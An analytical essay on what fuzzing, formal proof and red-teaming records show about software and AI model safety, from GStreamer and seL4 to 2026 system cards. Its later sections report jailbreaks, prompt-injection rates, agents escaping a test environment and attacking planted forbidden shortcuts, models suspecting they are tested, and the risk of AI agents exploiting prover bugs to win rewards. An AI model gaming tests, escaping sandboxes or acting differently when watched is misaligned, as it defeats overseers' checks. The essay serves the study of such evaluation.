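GStreamer opens media files on many Linux computers. OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing it for seven years when a security researcher at GitHub found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* attributes their survival to low coverage. GStreamer had only two active fuzz targets, compared with 139 for OpenSSL, and they covered about 19% of its code. The fuzzer had never run the rest, so the years of fuzzing gave no evidence that it was safe. Maintainers can easily miss such gaps because they feel protected once they have enrolled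 a project. In some projects the build fails and OSS-Fuzz tests nothing.

More coverage would not have been enough. In an example from the same article, a fuzzer runs one function of a web server 1,910 times without a failure. The function divides by 4,312 minus a number that the user supplies, so it crashes if that number is 4,312. Other flaws need inputs that fuzzers avoid in order to run faster. One in the library libxml2 needs a file of more than two gigabytes, while AFL limits inputs to about a megabyte. The midpoint bug in binary search also survived because tests did not use inputs large enough to trigger it.

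AI models have begun to fill these gaps, at first by writing the missing fuzz targets. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities* reports that the flaws found this way in 2024 included one that had been in OpenSSL for about two decades. In 2026, the team behind the FuzzingBrain agents reported 62 vulnerabilities in 26 open-source projects, including another OpenSSL flaw that was 25 years old but of low severity. According to FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign*, the team found that flaw when they repaired a broken fuzz target that had been hiding it.

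Agents can also search in a way that fuzzers can't. Shafique and colleagues describe how theirs audited code before the final fuzzing:

1. An agent reads the source and picks out suspicious operations, such as an error path that skips some clean-up code.
2. It works out what an input would need to contain for the program to reach that point.
3. It writes such an input and runs the program with sanitizers switched on.
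4. If the sanitizer reports an error, the agent uses the details to locate and repair the fault.

In the agents' version of the command shell `dash`, this exposed an endless loop that occurred only after a syntax error in an input containing a zero byte. But the method is not thorough. In another program, an agent fixed one leak of system resources, then the next round of auditing found three more of the same kind, and a later round found another.

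The web server example shows how such a method affects the value of an old record. By the rule of three, 1,910 clean runs put the failure rate below about 0.16% for inputs like the fuzzer's. That is accurate, since a fuzzer that picks the 32-bit number at random will choose 4,312 about once in 4.3 billion tries. But a person or an AI agent who reads the division in the code can see at once that 4,312 triggers the failure. Their chance of causing it is nearly 100%, and the fuzzer's record is almost no help in predicting that. The record is still useful against attackers who have only the old fuzzer, because they would need exponentially more machines to find each further bug. Once a better method is widely available, attackers can use it too, and defenders are in roughly the position they were in during their first session on OSS-Fuzz.

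Maintainers then have to deal with the results. In August 2025, Michael told fellow developers of the video software FFmpeg, in *fuzzer and security issues*, that OSS-Fuzz listed 57 open issues, 17 of them security vulnerabilities. New ones seemed to be arriving faster, and some reports now came entirely from Google's AI system Big Sleep. The stream of security issues had helped to delay the next release. After the first 29 flaws in GStreamer, Solar Designer (2026), who runs a security mailing list, relayed more than ten further vulnerabilities in March and another batch in April.

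### Ruling out a class of flaw

Every method so far removes flaws one at a time, but programmers can also choose a language in which some flaws are impossible to write. In C and C++, a program can read or write outside the memory set aside for it, or use memory it has already released. The Rust compiler rejects code that could misuse released memory, and Rust programs check array positions as they run. Programmers can switch off some of these protections, but only in sections they mark as unsafe.

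Around 2019, Google began writing much of Android's new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages, but it left most of the old C and C++ in place. In *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), its security team reported that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and from 223 a year to fewer than 50. The explanation is the slow depletion of vulnerabilities in old code that Ozment and Schechter had observed. The team estimates that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code, so once new code stops adding memory errors, the total falls as the old code ages.

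*Rust in Android*, a follow-up from November 2025, reported that memory vulnerabilities made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities. Android then had about five million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory vulnerability, caught before release. Android's C and C++ code had historically had about 1,000 memory vulnerabilities per million lines.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the effect of the language. People have searched the C and C++ code for flaws for much longer than the Rust code. Google also chose which components to write in Rust, and it was improving its fuzzing and other defences in the same years. A percentage can fall because other kinds of vulnerability become more common, but here the absolute number fell too. These factors don't seem able to explain a difference of more than a thousandfold.

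The guarantee covers only the kinds of flaw the compiler checks for. When Miller and colleagues fuzzed 14 Unix utilities rewritten in Rust, three hung, compared with one of the standard versions. Shirai and Nourry (2026) compared OSS-Fuzz projects by language and found that fuzzers detected bugs relatively often in both C++ and Rust. A low proportion of the Rust bugs were vulnerabilities, but those tended to be more critical.

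### Repairing a program and repairing a model

Bloch's correction to the midpoint formula changed no other line of the library, and anyone could check the fix definitively by rerunning the search that had failed. But in the larger utilities that Shafique and colleagues' agents wrote, fixing one feature often broke another. The agents usually noticed if a test covered the broken feature, because that test had passed before and now failed.

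Retraining a language model, by contrast, can change its behaviour on any prompt. Laboratories can also use narrower fixes, such as filters around the model. Rerunning the failing prompt once doesn't show whether the repair worked, because nearly every failure of a model that draws its answers at random is flaky, like the OSS-Fuzz bugs that developers mostly left unfixed.

The improvement in OpenBSD also depended on much of its code staying the same. Ozment and Schechter could observe old code getting safer because 61% of the lines in the final version had not changed since before the study began. Those lines kept whatever safety they had gained from years of searching and fixing. A retrained model has no comparable unchanged part, and a model trained from scratch is equivalent to entirely new code. Models trained in similar ways probably share many weaknesses, so prompts that broke the last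 model are worth trying on the next. Finding no failures in the last model is much weaker evidence about the next, because the next has different parameters.

Rescorla's inequality favours reporting more strongly for AI laboratories than it did for software vendors. Public attacks on software did a lot of damage because users were slow to install fixes. A laboratory that runs its model on its own servers can update it for everyone at once, which makes C_pub small and reporting worthwhile even when *p* is low. This assumes that the laboratory has a working fix, and it doesn't apply to models that people have downloaded, since the developer can't change those copies.

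No field record can include flaws that nobody has found. Suppose a project has ten flaws, and fuzzers find six of them within five days while the other four go unnoticed for 20 years. Until someone finds those four, the record will contain only flaws found within five days. Ding and Le Goues's five-day median has this limitation, and the OpenSSL flaw found in 2024 could not have appeared in their data.

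Records of AI failures will probably have larger gaps than records of software flaws. A crash leaves an error report and a file that reproduces it, and most users want the program fixed. Someone who persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon has got what they wanted and has no reason to report it. The records would therefore miss failures that have already happened, perhaps many times, as well as those that nobody has triggered yet.

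## Case reports of software that was proved correct

Most field records of fuzzing come from software whose developers never tried to prove anything about it. A few teams have proved important properties of working software, and some of them counted the faults they found in the process or let outsiders attack the finished software.

### Faults found per day of work on SHOLIS

SHOLIS advises the crew of a Royal Navy ship on whether a helicopter can safely take off or land. It compares sensor readings with the limits for each type of helicopter and raises an alarm when conditions exceed them. *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 2000) describes how the developers used proof at two stages. They wrote the specification in Z, a mathematical notation, and worked through about 150 proofs to check that it was consistent and safe. These were careful arguments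 on paper, with some help from tools, rather than strictly formal proofs.

The developers then wrote the program in SPARK, a restricted form of the language Ada. SPARK's tools turned the code and its annotations into about 9,000 conditions to prove. Some were about whether the safety-critical code met its specification, and the rest were about whether any part of the program could stop with an error such as a division by zero. The tools proved 6,800 of the conditions automatically. One type of condition is that A + B doesn't overflow in the expression (A + B) / 2, so SPARK's users were checking for the midpoint bug about ten years before Bloch reported it in Java's library.

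The project took 19 person-years, and the team recorded 330 faults. The first two columns of figures come from *Fault Breakdown*, and the last divides one by the other for the phases whose main purpose was to find faults:

| Phase | Faults found (%) | Effort (%) | Faults per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 3.25 | 5 | |
| Proof on the specification | 16 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| High-level design | 1.5 | 2 | |
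| Detailed design, coding and informal tests | 26.25 | 17 | |
| Unit tests (single routines) | 15.75 | 25 | 0.6 |
| Integration tests | 1.25 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Proof on the code | 5.25 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| System validation tests | 21.5 | 9.5 | 2.3 |
| Acceptance tests | 1.25 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Other, such as management and training | 8 | 32 | |

Proof on the specification found roughly 50 faults in about half a person-year. Unit testing found about as many but took almost five person-years. Testing still found more faults overall, with the four formal test phases finding 40% of them for 37% of the effort, while the two kinds of proof found 21% for 7%.

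Two teams had reviewed the specification before the proofs began. While the provers worked, other engineers spent a similar amount of effort studying the same document and writing about 300 pages of system tests. The provers found 50 faults in the specification and the test writers found four. King and colleagues think this is because the provers had to understand the specification more deeply. Eleven of the faults were contradictions, such as an operation that broke a rule in the specification that was meant to always hold. In six other cases, the proof would have succeeded, but the engineer writing it noticed that the specification described the wrong behaviour.

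The order of the phases also affected the results. Proof on the specification was the first phase devoted to finding faults, so it had the most left to find, whereas most of the code proof came after a lot of unit testing. King and colleagues looked at a sample of the faults from unit testing and concluded that code proof would have found them too. But testing rather than proof exposed faults in two small, critical calculations, because SPARK's tools could not reason precisely about rounding. System validation often found mistakes in the requirements, which nobody can detect by proving that code matches a specification.

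In *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects*, Littlewood (2016) objects to counting faults at all, because users want a reliable system and removing rare faults barely improves reliability. Removing fifty faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years prevents one failure per century, while removing a single fault that causes a failure once a year prevents a hundred. According to Littlewood, operational testing is the only known method whose chance of finding a fault rises with that fault's contribution to unreliability, although it may be a very inefficient way to improve a system.

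This objection weakens the case for code proof in particular. King and colleagues say that code proof mostly revealed errors that would occur only in very unlikely circumstances, whereas unit and integration tests found faults that could have appeared in realistic use. Code proof found twice as many faults per unit of effort as unit testing, but it may have improved reliability less. The team did not analyse how severe the faults were, so the data don't show whether it did.

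The proof times from the 1990s are also out of date. Chapman (2016), who worked on SHOLIS, recalls in *systemsafety Digest, Vol 44, Issue 32* that he waited overnight or whole weekends for the prover in 1996, and says that by 2016 the tools could recheck the entire system in a few minutes.

### The seL4 microkernel

A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls how other programs share the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues proved that the C code of one such kernel follows an abstract specification of what each operation may do. The proof rules out crashes and any other departure from the specification.

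The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, says that the proof covers 7,500 lines of the C and is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of C. Design, documentation, programming and proof took about 25 person-years, including research and new tools. Lin (2026), in *Paper Notes*, puts the seL4-specific part of the proof at about 11 person-years. At that rate, one person proves about three lines of C per working day.

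The original proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the code that starts the machine were all correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes the team's later proof that the kernel's machine code behaves as its C code does, which removed the need to trust the compiler. The team also proved that the kernel enforces its access rules. That proof was necessary because a kernel can follow its specification and still leak data if the specification allows it. Trustworthy Systems compares the original proof to a contract in which you, as the customer, "might have said something you didn't mean".

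### A fuzzer against a verified compiler

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, so a compiler bug can make a program misbehave even if its source code has been proved correct. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), the proof shows that if CompCert finishes compiling a program, and the program does nothing that the C language leaves undefined, the compiled code behaves as the source code specifies.

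Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and ten other compilers with a fuzzer called Csmith:

1. Csmith generates a random C program that has only one correct result. This is the hard part, because C has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour that the program must avoid.
2. Several compilers translate the program, and the tester runs each version.
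3. If the results differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and the majority usually indicates which.

Comparing the compilers' results serves as the oracle. This would miss a mistake that every compiler made, which could happen given how often Knight and Leveson's program versions failed together. But Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result.

Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested, at first including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. In one case, a program checked whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1, and CompCert translated the check so that it came out false. This bug and five similar ones were in CompCert's front end, which the proof did not cover at the time. Two more bugs came from the proof's model of the PowerPC processor, which,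 like Bentley's proof, allowed numbers that the machine couldn't store. The model set no limit on the number in a 16-bit instruction field, so CompCert produced instructions containing numbers such as −44,432, which don't fit. Another program, the assembler, caught these before they did any harm.

CompCert's developers responded partly by extending the proof to more of the front end. Yang and colleagues then tested the new version for about six years of processor time and found no mistranslations. Csmith found bugs in the middle stages of all the other compilers, where code is rearranged to make it faster, but none in CompCert's middle stages, which the proof covers.

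Csmith also found missing cases in a later version of CompCert, where the compiler stopped with an internal error, according to a CompCert developer's reply to Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*. These failures are consistent with the theorem, which covers only programs that CompCert finishes compiling. Engineers who use CompCert can also avoid its unproved parts. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a nuclear plant control system whose developers strictly avoid CompCert's unproved extensions.

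### Bugs in verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that must agree on shared data even when some of them crash or messages get lost. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code, fuzzed the network and file system, and found 16 bugs:

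| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | Servers could carry out the same request twice without violating the specification |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |
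| Protocols for reaching agreement | 0 | |

The proofs mainly concerned the protocols, which are notoriously hard to implement. Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for protocol bugs during a search that lasted more than eight months. In one year of reports on four unverified systems that companies use, they counted 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing total bug counts between the verified and unverified systems, because the unverified ones are much larger and have far more users.

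One crash happened inside code that a tool had generated from verified code. The proof didn't cover memory use, and a function that called itself once per missing request ran out of memory when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind.

Fonseca and colleagues changed a few lines of IronFleet to switch off its protection against duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers didn't regard this as a bug because they had never understood the guarantee to cover duplicates, and the prover could not be used to settle that disagreement.

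The connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools typically came to only a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for just those parts, and the tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs. The proofs reduced the work of testing because less code needed it.

### Attacks on partly verified aircraft

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme called HACMS to test whether formal methods could protect vehicles from hackers. Fisher explains in *DARPA’s HACMS Program* that researchers developed their tools on a small quadcopter, and specialists then applied them to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. A professional red team assessed the vehicles at the start and again later.

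According to WIRED's *Computer Scientists Close In on Perfect, Hack-Proof Code*, the red team could at first have taken over the helicopter almost as easily as a home Wi-Fi network. After engineers rebuilt key parts of the software, the team failed despite having six weeks and more access than a real attacker could expect. In a later flight test, attackers used rogue camera software and an infected USB stick. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) reports that they compromised some subsystems but could not affect the aircraft's safe operation.

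By Kaur's reasoning, six weeks of attacks by one team count as a single trial, but this one is fairly informative because the same kind of attack had worked on the earlier software. The trial can't distinguish the effect of the proofs from that of the new design, which isolated the flight controls from less trusted software such as the camera's. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* shows how much that isolation matters. Hackers got into a quadcopter with conventional software through its camera, overwrote the encryption keys for the radio link and flew the aircraft back to their own base.

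Because the rebuilt helicopter's camera software was contained, it didn't have to be correct. Defences that fix an AI agent's plan before it reads untrusted text work on the same principle.

### Amazon's alternative to full proof

ShardStore, a program that stores customers' data on disks in Amazon's S3 service, has more than 40,000 lines of Rust, and its engineers change it continually. Verifying that much code at the rate of the seL4 proof would take nearly 60 person-years, and the proof would need repair after every change. In *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node in Amazon S3* (2021), Bornholt and colleagues explain why they chose automated checks that ordinary engineers could maintain.

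The ShardStore team wrote simple programs, called reference models, that behaved as ShardStore should. A complicated index on disk, for example, had to give the same answers as a plain table in memory. A property-based testing tool generated random sequences of operations, including crashes and restarts, ran them on both ShardStore and the model, and reported any difference. The team used model checking to look for bugs that depend on the order in which parallel processes run.

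These checks stopped 16 bugs from reaching customers, including subtle problems with crashes or parallel processes. Engineers without a background in formal methods also learned to extend the models. The count doesn't include bugs the checks missed, so we can't tell how much a full proof would have added. But a crash at the wrong moment also lost data in one of the systems Fonseca and colleagues studied, where the proof did not cover the code that wrote to disk. A random test of the whole program can find such a bug even if nobody thought to specify that code separately.

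### Flaws reported in 2026

AI has since made proofs much easier to write. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression library, and proved parts of it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes removing the theorems and documentation so that the code wouldn't look verified, then having a Claude agent attack it. In 105 million fuzzing runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code.

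It did find two bugs elsewhere. The part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which had no proofs, used the file size stated in an archive without checking it and could run out of memory. The other bug was in Lean's own runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To reserve space for *n* bytes, the runtime added 24 to *n*. If *n* was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped around to 23, so the program reserved 23 bytes and then tried to read a practically unlimited amount into them. This is the same kind of overflow as the midpoint bug, in C++ code that the proofs assumed was correct. The release notes from Lean (2026) record a fix in April.

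*Keel* (2026) compares verified and unverified software more directly. Keel is a verified program that checks safety certificates inside the Linux kernel, and its developers fuzzed it alongside an unverified checker for the same certificates. In about 64 million tests, Keel never crashed, hung or caused a memory error. The unverified checker had several bugs, including one that a 180-byte certificate could trigger. The developers fuzzed Keel to test the proof's assumptions, such as that a real compiler handles the code the way they modeled it.

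Such assumptions are easy to overlook. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (2026) describes a compiler that stored values in a part of the processor that Apple's operating system reserves. The proof's model covered the processor but not the operating system, so it had no obvious place to state that rule. Ordinary tests caught the mistake.

Proof doesn't always find bugs that tests would miss. According to *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), a proof revealed that a routine in the SymCrypt library could overwrite its own output, but the SymCrypt team found the same bug independently by comparing implementations. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports that a large verification effort found no new memory vulnerabilities in the library, which was already heavily tested, though it did find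 errors and missing warnings in the documentation. Users still gained a useful guarantee for each verified function.

The company Cryspen's cryptographic libraries have caused a public dispute. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities in two of them. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant and a false proof about how the program converts data to bytes.

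In February, when Kobeissi had published only five vulnerabilities, Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Bhargavan also described nine years of experience with HACL*, an older library of 135,000 lines of code generated from a verified source. Its developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified code that connect the library to different machines.

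Both sides could be partly right, because a program can be correct even if its specification is wrong. But a proof against a wrong specification doesn't give users a reason to trust the program. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic code, and says projects differ in how clearly they tell users what they have proved.

Proof tools have bugs too, as the unsound neural network verifiers did. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes how fuzzing led to fifty fixes in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two bugs in its kernel, the small program that checks every proof. According to Lean's notes, only a malicious program that already had simpler ways to cheat could exploit the first. The second was more serious because it also defeated the procedure Lean recommends for checking untrusted proofs. It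 was discovered through an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, which Ramana Kumar had produced with AI assistance. A separately written checker did not have this bug, but according to Lean, Kumar had found a different bug in that checker, and a single false proof could exploit both.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used a mismatch outside the kernel. For a request for one byte at an extremely distant position in a text, Lean's logic gave an empty result, while its compiled code returned the whole text. Together, these results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which anything can be proved. Lean can list a proof's assumptions, and the list for this proof shows that it relies on the compiler.

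Honest programmers are unlikely to stumble on a fault that makes a verification tool accept a false proof. The risk is greater if an AI agent is rewarded whenever the tool accepts its proof, because the reward encourages it to search for such faults. Fonseca and colleagues noted in 2017 that bugs in verification tools matter more when the programmer is an adversary.

### How selection affects the record

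Most of these teams chose software that was relatively easy to prove correct. SHOLIS ran as one process on one processor, and King and colleagues doubt that they could have achieved as much with a heavily distributed system. The designers of seL4 shaped the kernel to make the proof manageable. Teams that abandon a proof rarely publish a report, so nobody can calculate from these cases how often such projects succeed or what they typically cost.

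The people who report the results often have a stake in them. Three of the SHOLIS study's four authors worked for the company that built the system's software and owned the SPARK tools. They acknowledge that a commercial project isn't an experiment, and that 330 faults from one project are too few to be conclusive.

Csmith and the study by Fonseca and colleagues are better evidence, because outsiders searched for the bugs. They also allow a comparison within each system, since the same teams wrote the verified and unverified parts of CompCert and Verdi. Most of the bugs were in the unverified parts, so even if teams that write proofs are unusually careful programmers, that alone doesn't explain why the verified parts did so well.

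The comparison isn't entirely fair, though. Code that deals with networks, disks and other people's software is messier than the code at the centre of a system, and would probably have more bugs even without any proofs. Engineers also tend to prove the parts they can specify precisely. The clean record of those parts is good evidence that proof works there, but not evidence of what it would achieve for behaviour nobody has managed to specify.

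## What AI laboratories report about their own testing

When a laboratory releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes how it tested the model and what it concluded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both appeared in the first week of September. The two companies released successors in November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the September figures don't describe the newest models. Two outside organisations have published their own results for GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio, which assesses the risk of biological misuse, published *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

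### Who searched and for how long

In most of these tests, testers look for jailbreaks. They worry most about universal ones, which work for many different forbidden requests. Both companies pair their models with classifiers, separate programs that scan conversations and block dangerous ones. Outside testers usually attack the model and its classifiers together.

| Model and tester | What they looked for | Effort reported | Outcome |
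|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Trajectory Labs | Working exploits for known software flaws | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | None from Fable 5.1 alone, but 11 candidate breaks |
| Fable 5.1, 10a Labs | Output usable in a cyberattack | Over 6,700 prompts, hours not given | None |
| Fable 5.1, Gray Swan | Exploits in 24 scenarios, and answers to 200 harmful or borderline questions | Number of attempts not given | No exploits, two useful answers |
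| Fable 5.1, Anthropic | Completed cyberattacks in a test environment | Up to 400 calls per attempt, eight runs per model | About as robust as Fable 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | Jailbreaks, especially universal ones | 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of the search | New jailbreaks, which OpenAI then mitigated |
| GPT-6 Astra, four private organisations | Serious jailbreaks | Not given | None that met OpenAI's criteria |
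| GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio | Biological capabilities and weak safeguards | 18 days from first access to final report | One weakness, which OpenAI repaired |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, AISI | Ability to break into a company network, with safeguards off | 12 runs | Success in all 12 |

OpenAI reported 200,000 GPU-hours for one measured portion of its automated red-teaming of Astra, equivalent to a thousand A100 chips running for about eight days. The figure counts only the computing used by the model under attack, not by the models that wrote the attacks. For the earlier GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported more than 700,000 GPU-hours spent searching for universal jailbreaks. The lower figure for Astra doesn't show that OpenAI searched less, because it is incomplete and OpenAI says its automated attackers have become more efficient.

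Neither company's account of its red-teaming includes a total cost or the number of people who took part. The published evidence therefore doesn't show how much the laboratories spend on searching for failures, or what share of their safety work this represents.

### What the results rule out

Anthropic's main claim is that it found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Such a jailbreak would be easy to find, easy to turn into an attack, useful for many tasks and a large improvement on the attacker's existing tools. This is a much narrower claim than that the safeguards held, and Anthropic says it doesn't expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust.

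The 11 candidate breaks from Trajectory Labs show how much the failure count depends on the oracle. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic decided that one was a permitted repair of a flaw and that the other ten consisted of requests its policy allows. Four of those ten sessions ended with a working exploit, which the testers completed with help from a second, less capable model. Anthropic doesn't count them as failures of Fable 5.1, partly because it expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided. Running the weaker model alone on the same tasks would test that expectation. Without that baseline, readers can't tell how much Fable 5.1 contributed.

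The number of trials also limits what the clean results can show. If the 6,700 prompts from 10a Labs were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate of similar prompts below about one in 2,200. But prompts from one team tend to resemble one another, so the real limit is higher. Even if Gray Swan's 24 scenarios without an exploit were independent, the true success rate could be as high as 12%.

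The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports another zero, for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July. Planted instructions did not hijack the model in any of the 129 browser scenarios, which gives an upper limit of 2.3% on the success rate. In a broader test by Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against the same model 2.0% of the time. Prompt injection had clearly become harder, but the zero applied only to the browser test.

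To compare two smaller models, OpenAI had GPT-6 Sol carry out 50,319 coding tasks taken from its staff's past work, then used an automated judge to look for misbehaviour. The judge raised 42 serious flags, compared with 66 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, a gap that would be fairly unlikely by chance. Neither model received a flag at the next level of severity, so the upper limit for such cases is about 6 per 100,000 tasks. This limit applies only to tasks like those of OpenAI's staff and to misbehaviour that the judge can detect.

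A model that suspects a test may also behave better than usual. GPT-6 Sol's written reasoning showed such suspicion in 4.8% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.75% in the original work. When OpenAI excluded every task in which any compared model had shown suspicion, GPT-6 Sol still received about 37% fewer serious flags than its predecessor, almost the same reduction as when those tasks were included. This is reassuring, although a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

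Far fewer trials are enough when the result is a success. AISI built a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs. If the true success rate were below 78%, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be less than 5%. AISI had switched off the safeguards, so the result shows how much damage the model could do if they failed, but not how likely they are to fail.

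Some tests have no clear line between passing and failing. Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards for vetted users, could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants used the model on two research scenarios, and in 27 of the 32 responses they said the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model was below its threshold. Mowshowitz agrees but objects that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have crossed the threshold. Without a limit set in advance, each modest increase can look acceptable.

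### Bug bounties and the Fable 5 jailbreak

A bug bounty pays outsiders for the flaws they report. Before Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, participants in one such programme spent more than 1,000 hours attacking its safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. The strength of a search like this depends on the participants' skill and the rewards on offer, as well as the hours they spent.

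SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that soon after the release, a hacker claimed to have broken the safeguards and Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. The US government then imposed export controls over a jailbreak technique, and Anthropic had to withdraw the model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases.

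The bounty's result may still have been accurate, because a jailbreak can cause alarm without being universal. But it was a poor guide to whether anyone would find a jailbreak serious enough to take the model offline within weeks. Seven years of fuzzing GStreamer gave similarly little warning of the 29 flaws a researcher found by other means.

Anthropic has also paid people to attack live systems with prompt injections. It ran its first week-long bounty of this kind in May, for Claude Opus 4.8. Its June system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes another bounty. A live bounty can test parts of a product that a fixed benchmark leaves out, such as the software that connects the model to a browser.

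### Repairs and regressions

Laboratories respond to a failure by retraining the model, adding or adjusting classifiers, or restricting the accounts that exploit it. OpenAI describes these measures as layers, meaning that an attack that gets past one may still be stopped by the next.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concentrated on retraining. It trained the model against an automated attacker called GPT-Red, then measured how often the model refused a fixed set of attack prompts with the classifiers switched off. On cybersecurity prompts, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledges that this exaggerates the improvement, because it designed the prompts to break earlier models. A fairer comparison would also include attacks designed to break Astra. OpenAI did take half the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in training, which guards against rewarding a model that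 has only learned to recognise one attacker's style.

OpenAI's description doesn't give the number of prompts, but readers can estimate it from the margins of error. GPT-5.5 refused 57% of the same cybersecurity prompts, with a margin of 5.1 percentage points. The margin for a percentage is approximately

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n),

which gives *n* ≈ 360. That is plenty to confirm a jump from 59% to 91.5%, but it can't reveal failures that occur once in several thousand prompts.

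Adding a classifier is faster than retraining a model and leaves the model's own behaviour unchanged, but classifiers also block legitimate work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, at launch, Fable 5's safeguards sent queries to a less capable model in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that some of those queries were harmless. SecureBio found a similar trade-off when it tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 83% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless ones, up from 1%.

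Account monitoring limits how often an attacker can try. Even if a classifier blocks a jailbreak 99% of the time, someone who can make 300 independent attempts will probably get through. OpenAI can move a suspicious account to stricter settings, suspend it or ban it, so a single account may never reach 300 attempts, though an attacker with many accounts is harder to stop.

OpenAI also turned one failure into a permanent test, as programmers do with a bug they have fixed. Earlier in 2026, agents working on hard hacking exercises had escaped one of its test environments. OpenAI then planted forbidden shortcuts around similar exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol seriously attacked the shortcuts in 55% of the hardest cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised it to stress that finding no failures in such tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

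When OpenAI retried old jailbreaks on Astra, it found no material regressions. But the next round of training can undo a repair, and SecureBio found a regression in the following release, GPT-6.2 Astra. Like earlier models, it should have refused requests for help with evading safety screening, even with its classifiers off, but an early version rarely did. SecureBio delivered its first findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November, so the repair probably took about a week. The repaired model refused every request in that test.

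SecureBio found the regression by testing the model without its classifiers and comparing the result with those for earlier models. No user would have noticed it, because versions with all the safeguards on refused the requests throughout. If testers check only the complete system, they can miss a failure in one layer because another compensates for it.

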